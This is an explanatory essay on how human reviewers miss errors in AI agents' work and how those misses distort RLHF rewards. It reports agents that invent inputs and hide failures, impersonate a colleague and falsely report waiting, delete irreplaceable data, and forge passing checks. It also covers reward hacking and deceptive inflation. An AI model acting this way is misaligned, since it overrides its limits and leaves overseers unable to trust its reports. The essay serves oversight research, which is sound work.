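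Part of the effect may be due to boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After one in four searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses, the rarity of the target had little additional effect once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

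Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect, because the competing explanations fitted the data almost equally well. They also relied on participants' reports of their own attention and did not control it. If they are right about mind wandering, rare errors would lower a rater's $f$ as well as $d$, which would again reduce the chance of catching inconsistencies more than the chance of catching local errors.

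The effect has been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback improved the detection of rare targets, and these bursts also produced more false alarms. Planting extra errors in some of a rater's reports would be similar, and might also lead the rater to wrongly reject more passages.

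## Reviewing the work of long-running agents

The bus report contains both of the statements that contradict each other. Suppose the transport department instead asks an AI agent to find the depot's records, build a charging model and write the report. At step 6, the agent opens a survey that limits the depot to 40 buses a night. At step 20, the charging model stops with an error, and the agent gets past it by typing in a capacity of 65. The finished report recommends 65 buses and omits the limit of 40. The report is internally consistent, so even someone who read every word carefully could approve it. It conflicts with the agent's trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's messages, actions and tool results.

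### Evidence spread over messages, tools and files

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires. Horizon differs from output length, since an agent can take a hundred steps to change ten lines of code. They conclude from a survey of 1,547 papers that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as the horizon grows.

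An agent may also cause harm outside the product it delivers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer would have to find the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent, the renaming and the misdirected message.

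Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run, far wider than the typical gap between contradictory facts in Li and colleagues' stories. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, so a human reviewer would often have evidence to find. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. These figures depend on the AI annotator, which rated its own confidence as high for fewer than half of the records. The researchers also left out seven records longer than 200,000 characters, which people would find hardest to review.

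Sometimes the final answer doesn't come from the agents' work. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one collection, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written.

### Silent defects in short programs

People also miss faults in agents' work when there is little to read. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. Each task required a single function, such as one that totals gym members' charges and refunds. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, a fault that no visible check or failure message revealed. In the remaining two, the supplied checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

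Participants could submit their work only after it passed the checks. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

They resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%) and handed in faulty code in the other 43, a false positive rate of 61%. This is higher than the rate Wen and colleagues found on their reading task before RLHF. The result depends heavily on the choice of defects. Nine of 12 people resolved the defect in a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 did so in a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

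Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they resolved.

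Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Knowing the programming language seems to help, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who often delegate work to agents may be no better at checking it.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. More time may have helped them find the defect, but fixing it also takes time. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Counting a reviewer's clicks and keystrokes could therefore be misleading. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

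### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks.

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

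Generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, accounted for more than half of the failures. These checks can look thorough in a log without testing any particular requirement. In the billing task, rerunning the example might not reveal that the program ignored refunds.

Other participants considered what might go wrong but never produced diagnostic evidence, meaning a result that would differ if the defect were present. For example, someone could test how the billing program handled cancelled charges and learn nothing about refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the fault, because the total should be zero.

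In the 35 tasks where participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, they recognized it in 30 and misread the evidence in five. Readers of short stories missed a much larger share of the contradictions in front of them. Participants probably did better because someone who writes a test for refunds already has a question about refunds in mind. Direct questions helped Singer and colleagues' readers in much the same way.

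The tasks involved single functions, so nobody had to remember something from thousands of words earlier. The study therefore measures the effect of plausible work more than the effect of length. In a larger project, a reviewer would also have to work out which of many functions to test. However, participants had less at stake than professional developers, and one said they would have checked more if the tasks had seemed important.

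### Automation complacency

People tend to monitor a system less when it has been reliable, a pattern called automation complacency. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that people who supervise automated work get less of the practice they need to step in. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied this decline in monitoring in 1993. Unlike the vigilance decrement, complacency comes from experience of success and doesn't require a long, tiring session.

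In interviews before the experiment, 12 regular AI users described this happening to them. One checked a system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another looked closely at an agent's work only when something wasn't working. Several deliberately checked less to save time, but others said they realized only afterwards that they had checked too little.

A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The pattern resembles the short-lived alertness of readers in the experiment about Tom and the news.

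Feedback on the participants' own misses may work better. After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, although they made additional checks as often as before. More of their checks addressed the task's requirements, and they interpreted the results better. Practice could explain part of the gain, and one participant said the feedback made them suspect a trap. Outside an experiment, reviewers often never learn about the defects they missed.

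### Mistakes and harm that the outcome does not reveal

Agents' natural mistakes can be as hard to see as planted ones. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 in a command-line terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 biological data analyses. Terminal runs averaged 33 steps and software repairs 28, and some runs reached 200.

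Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. The annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People can therefore agree fairly well about mistakes in long runs when finding them is their only task and they have software built for it, though these scores don't measure how many mistakes both annotators missed.

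AI models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into 78 types. After its first mistake, an agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake. In 84.1% of failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a reviewer who read only the end of the record would usually see nothing wrong.

Wrong steps tend to come in short bursts. In terminal tasks, the step after a correct one was wrong 5.3% of the time, but the step after a wrong one was wrong 58.1% of the time. If the chance depends only on the previous step, the average burst lasts

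$$\frac{1}{1-0.581} \approx 2.4 \text{ steps}$$

For software repairs, where the second figure was 40.4%, the burst lasts about 1.7 steps. Afterwards the agent's steps look reasonable again, even though they may build on damaged work. A reviewer who reads five random steps of a 33-step run has a 28% chance of seeing any of a two-step burst and a 40% chance of seeing any of a three-step burst. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually.

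Some runs passed even though the agent caused harm. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The benchmark still scored the run as solved because the agent completed its assigned task. In other runs, agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check.

A safety audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. Some of these actions occurred in failed runs, so 65 is not the number of harmful runs that passed. The total is also approximate, because AI judges decided what counted as unsafe and disagreed more on this than on other questions.

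At about one unsafe action for every 39 runs, a reviewer would also face the problem of rare targets.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives reviewers another record to inspect. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether people could use this reasoning to predict what a model would do. For each of 60 examples, seven computer science graduate students read a harmful request and the model's reasoning about it, then predicted whether the final answer would be safe. One group could first study 100 examples with known outcomes.

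| Group | Accuracy | F1 for safe answers | Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied examples | 76% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| No examples | 78% | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The accuracy figures overstate how well people did. Up to 75% of the answers in the researchers' data were unsafe, and at that share, someone who always predicted "unsafe" would be right 75% of the time. F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, indicates weaker performance at identifying the safe answers.

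Studying examples didn't help, and it may have taught people to rely on misleading cues. Some used the length of the reasoning or words such as "illegal", which did not consistently predict the answer. But each group had only three or four people, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The participants found the work mentally taxing. One compared reading the 100 examples to reading a book and estimated it would take at least 12 hours, while another estimated 20, which works out to 7 to 12 minutes per example before making any predictions. Another participant thought careful annotation would deserve at least $20 an hour.

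More attention might not have improved the predictions much. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gave harmful instructions anyway. Someone who read every word carefully could still have guessed wrong because the text didn't contain the necessary information. Chan and colleagues got better predictions from a simple program that used the model's internal activity.

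### Size and speed in code review

Software teams routinely have one developer review another's changes before accepting them, so there are decades of data on how size and speed affect what reviewers find. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) collects some of the early results. In experiments, individuals usually caught 40% or less of the defects. Faster reviewers found fewer errors in the same amount of code. The last column below shows the speed multiplied by the error rate.

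| Data | Lines per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

In Russell's data, reviewers found about six errors an hour at every speed, so those who went through code five times as fast left many more errors behind. A manager who counted errors found per hour would not notice the difference.

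Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of 371 and 246 programs and found that review speed mattered even after controlling for developers' ability and other factors. These controls partly address the possibility that reviewers go faster through code with fewer errors. Individual reviewers working at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the code defects, but at that speed a 1,000-line change takes at least five hours.

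Evidence on the effect of size is weaker. Panko notes that experimenters had not varied size systematically. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that in 2,500 reviews at Cisco, the number of defects found per line fell sharply for changes of more than 200 lines. However, the company that sold the review software did the analysis, and large changes may differ from small ones in other ways. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large.

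Reviewers also spread their attention unevenly. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) tested the effect of moving a defective file from first to last place in a code change. The move lowered reviewers' odds of finding one kind of defect by 64% but made no difference for another kind.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for similar effects in 330,343 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Each extra file reduced the odds that reviewers commented on any given file by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would cut the odds by about 60%. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth, a much smaller difference. Requests with about ten files had the lowest rate of later bugs, while very small and very large ones had higher rates. Files with more comments were no less likely to need later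 fixes, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how well review protects against bugs.

How widely a change is spread may matter as much as its length. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that reviewers of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, were more likely to miss a security defect when a change affected more directories, and more likely to find one when the review took longer. A likely explanation, from *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), is that reviewers can easily spot an obvious mistake in the changed lines but need a mental model of the whole system to see effects elsewhere. Local errors and inconsistencies in a report differ in much the same way.

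### Reviewing changes that agents wrote

Coding agents can produce changes faster than teams can review them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects in which lines of code added rose by 281% in the first month after the projects adopted the Cursor agent. A team that had been reviewing 150 lines an hour would have to review about 570 an hour to keep up without working longer. In Russell's data, reviewers found less than half as many errors per line when their speed increased by that much. The extra review work might not last, since the increase in output faded after two months.

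But the same paper cites records from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per pull request was 91% higher in teams that used AI heavily. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Neither figure shows that reviewers found more defects. They may have taken greater care, or the changes may have been larger or harder to understand.

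*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes research finding that many agent-written changes receive no review at all. Where people do take part, they often direct the agent instead of inspecting the code independently. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tended either to be accepted immediately or to go through repeated failed revisions. An average review time can therefore hide a large group of changes that nobody examined closely.

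Comment counts may also be misleading. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that automated comments can make a review look more thorough than it was unless researchers separate them from human ones. If machines wrote the code and most of the comments, even a busy discussion may contain very little human checking.

### If failures are visible and reversible

Reviewers may not need to read everything. If a failure is obvious and the team can undo it, people could let agents work and step in only when something breaks. Dissanayake and colleagues also reject constant vigilance, because checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegation. They want people to recognize when the evidence they have is too weak to justify approval.

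Results from software repair give this approach some support. Agents did not catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of the tasks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues credit feedback such as failing tests and error messages for this success. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%, which the researchers attribute to poorer feedback. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of tasks could also explain part of the gap.

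Visible checks protect only against the failures they cover. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment assumed the code was correct because the tests passed, despite the warning in the instructions. When most failed runs end on a step that looks correct, a reviewer who waits for something to break will miss many of them.

The damage is also hard to undo. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring an agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would follow again. Restoring the agent also does not reverse its effects on other systems, such as the renamed account, and a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made.

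The case for limited review is therefore strongest for changes like thoroughly tested code that is not yet in use. It is much weaker for deletions, payments and messages to other people. A reviewer could concentrate on those actions and approve them before the agent takes them. In the Alex Turner run, that would have reduced the number of actions to review from 98 to two. But the system would first have to recognize such actions. A simple text search missed 77% of the unsafe actions in Rahman, Kim and colleagues' audit. Wang and colleagues also note that agent software often keeps no record of which outside changes it has already made.

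## What missed errors do to the reward signal

Training combines many ratings, so one rater's mistake matters little if other raters make the opposite one. If a rater in a bad mood gives the bus report a 6 and a more generous one gives it a 9, such differences largely cancel out over hundreds of ratings. Missing the conflict over charging can only raise the score, so those errors don't cancel out. If 93% of raters overlook the conflict, another thousand ratings will make the average more precise but leave it about as inflated, because about 93% of the new raters will overlook it too.

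### Noise and shared blind spots

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a general account of when averaging works. They assume that a rater's choice between outputs $y$ and $y'$ depends on the rater's state $s$ at the time, such as how stressed or attentive they are. The reward model then learns from the average preference over all the states in the data:

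$$\bar{p}(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sigma\big(r(y \mid s) - r(y' \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $r(y \mid s)$ is how good $y$ seems to a rater in state $s$, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in $r$ between two outputs into a probability, as in ordinary RLHF. If raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, their effects act like noise that averages out as the data grows. But when most raters are in a similar state for a long time, and it pushes their choices the same way, more data does not remove the bias.

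Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on the strain of distressing annotation work. They propose tests for its effects but have not measured them. A time limit is a simpler case because it usually applies to every rater on a project.

Correlated judgments also contain less information than their number suggests. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is $\rho$, then $n$ raters are worth

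$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters are worth about nine. High agreement doesn't rule out a shared blind spot.

How developers combine the ratings also matters. Suppose each rater independently has a 6.8% chance of noticing a factual error, the novelists' average recall. Averaging the scores leaves the expected penalty at 6.8% of what it should be, however many raters there are. If instead any single report of an error leads to a correction, three raters have a 19% chance of catching it and 20 raters have a 76% chance. This works only if different raters miss different things. Adding raters doesn't help if nobody can find the error in the time available. Acting on every report also means acting on false alarms.

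### The penalty for an error that few people notice

Let $w$ be the number of points a rater takes off after noticing an error, and $d_i$ the chance of noticing an error of type $i$. The expected penalty is

$$P_i = w\,d_i$$

The novelists' recall was 0.242 for character errors and 0.068 for factual ones. If both kinds are equally serious and each noticed error lowers the reward by 10 points, a character error lowers it by 2.42 points on average and a factual error by 0.68. The average penalty for a character error is then about 3.6 times as large. The exact ratio comes from two people working very fast, but any difference in how often raters notice two equally serious kinds of error makes the penalties unequal.

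Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, analyze the effects of training a model on such a reward. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that people shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI agent divides a limited budget of effort between several aspects of quality, with diminishing returns on each. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into aspects that the evaluation leaves out. "Effort" here only describes the result of training, so the proof doesn't require the agent to deliberate about a budget.

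Their model treats each aspect as either covered or not, but the same reasoning applies to partial coverage. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the best way to divide effort is in proportion to the square of each penalty. If raters noticed every error, characters and facts would each get 50% of the effort. At the novelists' recall, characters get 93% and facts 7%. A different assumption about diminishing returns would change these percentages, but characters would still get more. The imbalance matters less if training makes the model better at everything at once, because fixing characters then doesn't take effort away from facts.

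Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents use more tools, since each pair of tools can interact in new ways. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 things to evaluate and 20 tools give at least 210. They prove that the share of these things that evaluation covers falls toward zero if the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. The proof counts possible problems without weighing how likely or harmful they are. It also assumes that covering each one takes additional resources, although a single test of the finished work can sometimes cover many interactions.

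So far, we have treated $d_i$ as a fixed property of the raters. But a model can also reduce its penalty by making the same error in a way that raters are less likely to notice, which lowers $d_i$.

### An early demonstration with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. They trained small models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for it, and the other was to write a program. They then had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

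The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
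| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions when the reward came from judgments of arguments, and by 18.3 points on programming. Evaluators spent at least as much time checking as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds against 540).

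Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which evaluators easily caught. RLHF removed these visible contradictions without correcting the answers. The model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. The programs also had fewer obvious mistakes after RLHF and were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the program from after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

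When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The experiment has several limits as evidence about long outputs. The evaluators had to search a long passage, but the model's argument was short. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the set. This was a reasonable substitute, since it correlated with human judgments almost as well as two humans' judgments correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63). The models are also far weaker than current ones, which may make fewer mistakes but could hide the remaining ones better. And with only ten students, the increase in programming errors was barely statistically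 significant ($p = 0.049$).

The result is more worrying because the people whose judgments of arguments trained the first reward model had no time limit. Collecting feedback without time pressure did not prevent the model from learning to mislead people who judged it in a hurry.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a later study of medical answers, found a similar gap between approval and quality. Answers that won more comparisons tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria, for both short and long case descriptions. The study compares existing answers and doesn't show how training changed them, so it doesn't replicate the experiment. But it suggests that preferences can be a poor guide to quality in medicine, where mistakes matter a great deal.

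### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters may also have no chance of noticing a problem because it isn't in what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze RLHF with raters who observe only part of what an agent does. The rater guesses what happened from the visible part and rewards the agent accordingly. The apparent value of a run $\vec{s}$ is then

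$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B\big(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s})\big)\, G(\vec{s}')$$

where $O(\vec{s})$ is what the rater sees, $B$ is the probability the rater gives to each run that could have produced it, and $G$ is a run's true value. Ordinary RLHF trains the agent to maximize $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

Consider the agent that typed in a capacity of 65 after its charging model failed. Suppose that a report based on a working model is worth 10 points, one based on an invented capacity is worth −20, and an honest report that the calculation failed is worth 2. The rater sees a finished report that mentions no failure, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid one. The report then seems to be worth

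$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 7$$

Hiding the failure earns a reward of 7 and admitting it earns 2, so training favors hiding it. Honesty earns more only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above about 27%.

Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent does better on the training objective by making the rater overestimate its work more. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent. In their example, an agent installing software can redirect error messages away from the log the rater reads. In small simulations, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at exactly the level of rater suspicion that the theory predicted.

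A very suspicious rater causes the opposite problem, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. The agent spends resources proving it did good work, at the expense of the work itself. They compare this to a PhD student who fills a one-hour meeting with last week's results and leaves no time to plan the next week. An agent trained by suspicious raters might likewise add pages of logs and explanations to a report, giving the next rater even more to read.

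They prove that if RLHF under partial observation produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the optimal policy doesn't maximize apparent value, the learned policy must show at least one of these behaviors relative to the optimal one. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that raters choose according to a standard mathematical model, and that the same events always look the same to the rater. Real raters are less orderly, so the researchers expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

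If developers knew exactly how raters form their beliefs, they could sometimes correct for what raters can't see by working backwards from the ratings to the raters' values. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior, while a version with this knowledge found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck. In other situations, even perfect knowledge of raters' beliefs isn't enough. For example, if a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, no amount of feedback can show how much the rater would mind the suppression.

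Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend this approach to people who can see everything but still misjudge it. In an example they cite, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered in front of it, and evaluators watching a video rewarded it because they thought it had succeeded. If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could treat the reward as approval of grasping. In the same way, they could treat a score of 8 for the bus report as a score for a report without contradictions, but only if they knew that the rater had missed the conflict. Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to represent what people believe, but they have not yet tested the idea.

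The model that learns the reward can also lack information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has to estimate hidden facts about a situation, such as what a user wants. The paper divides the error in the learned reward into parts, one of which shrinks as people make more comparisons. Another comes from the learner's inaccurate estimates of the hidden facts and stays the same size until those estimates improve. These two parts correspond to noise and a shared blind spot, except that here the learner has the blind spot.

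### One score for many steps

Even an accurate score for a long task doesn't say which steps earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the update for each step $t$ is proportional to

$$(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R$ is the score for the whole task, $b$ is the usual score for such tasks, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the model's probability of taking action $a_t$ in the situation $s_t$. The important part is that $R - b$ is the same for every step. If the bus report gets an 8 and the usual score is 6, training makes opening the survey at step 6 more likely, and also makes typing in 65 at step 20 more likely.

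Over many runs this can correct itself, because runs with a harmful step should get lower scores on average. But raters have to notice the harm, and if they never do, no number of runs is enough. The average difference in score between runs with and without an error of type $i$ is $w\,d_i$, and the number of runs needed to detect that difference is proportional to $1/(w\,d_i)^2$. At the novelists' recall, learning that a factual error is bad would take almost 13 times as many runs as learning the same about an equally serious character error.

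The alternative is to reward individual steps, which gives the model much more specific feedback. The rater then has to decide whether each action was sensible given everything the agent knew at that point, rather than whether the finished work does what the task required. For the bus report, judging the finished work means comparing passages thousands of words apart, and perhaps also checking the agent's record for things the report leaves out.

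Rating each step separately is probably easier for local errors, since each judgment concerns a short passage. But someone judging step 20 has to remember the survey from step 6 to see what is wrong with typing in 65. Even at one minute per step, rating the average terminal run in Rahman, Kim and colleagues' study would take over half an hour. And when a failure builds up gradually, a rater could reasonably approve most of the steps even though the run as a whole fails.

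Outcome rewards and step rewards also encourage different ways of misleading raters. An agent rewarded only for the outcome can gain by faking a good result, while one rewarded for each step can gain by taking steps that look sensible but achieve little. Outcome rewards are therefore more attractive when the result can be checked without relying on a rater's impression. Step rewards are more attractive for actions such as deletions, where a good result would not excuse a bad step.

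### Longer answers get higher rewards

A preference for length is the best-documented flaw in learned rewards. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a reward model on public preference data from Anthropic. It predicted people's choices correctly 80.7% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 56.9% when they preferred the shorter one. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 58% of the time, so the model could do fairly well by relying partly on length.

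Zhao and colleagues then trained the reward model to ignore the link it had learned between length and reward. The two figures moved closer together, to 73.6% and 65.7%, and overall accuracy barely changed. A language model trained with the corrected rewards wrote answers averaging 174 tokens instead of 254. It did better in comparisons that adjusted for length, so much of the extra text had apparently added little.

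The lawyers' comparisons help to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. Reversing which output was longer cut their choices of the excellent one from 70.3% to 43.7%. Let $q$ be the advantage from quality and $l$ the advantage from length, both in percentage points above or below an even split. Then

$$q + l = 20.3 \qquad q - l = -6.3$$

which gives $l = 13.3$ and $q = 7.0$. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage, which is also what Yang and colleagues estimate. The calculation assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it. It also counts any useful detail that made the output longer as an effect of length.

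The preference for longer answers may reverse when the difference in length is large. In *Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), 29 professional annotators compared Chinese answers that averaged only about 440 characters. They tended to favor the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though the researchers say neither tendency was very pronounced. Zhao and colleagues found a roughly similar curve in their reward model, where the reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or fell slightly. Neither result shows what happens with reports of thousands of words. A rater comparing a 3,000-word report with a 9,000-word one might take the extra length as a sign of thoroughness or resent having to read it.

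Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the preference for longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher among AI judges, and 3 places higher in simulated six-turn conversations. These figures compare answers to the same question ranked by the same judge and adjust for which model wrote them, but the longer answers could still have been more complete.

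A reward that favors length pushes the model toward outputs with more errors, because longer answers contain more mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of the facts in AI-written biographies were correct at 100 words, but only 90.5% at around 500 words. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the longer biography has between eight and nine times as many false ones.

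### Preferences that people make up on the spot

All of this assumes that a rater has a preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often don't. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions again months later. People without a preference answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In other cases, they form a preference during the task from whatever catches their attention, so a different order or wording could change their choice.

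In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators tended to err in a particular direction, so their errors may not cancel out in a large dataset as random noise would. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers recommend testing annotators by repeating items, rewording them and changing their order, then giving less weight to inconsistent answers.

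The argument is strongest for questions about values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and most people who saw both passages on charging side by side would agree that something was wrong. The argument could still apply to long outputs, because a rater who has skimmed two 9,000-word reports has to choose one and may do so based on the opening paragraph or the number of tables.

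Ghafouri and colleagues' tests would help find raters who choose carelessly, but not a rater who reliably misses factual conflicts, because that person would give the same answer every time. The researchers note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will likewise seem perfectly consistent.

### Tests, rubrics and AI graders

Developers may no longer depend on hurried raters for long tasks, because tests, rubrics and AI graders can do the judging instead. Yang and colleagues describe preferences and rubrics as the two main sources of feedback for training where no automatic check exists. They cite work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with preferences, and did better in medicine and science than those trained with simple overall ratings. Leading labs have not made public how much they still rely on human judgment.

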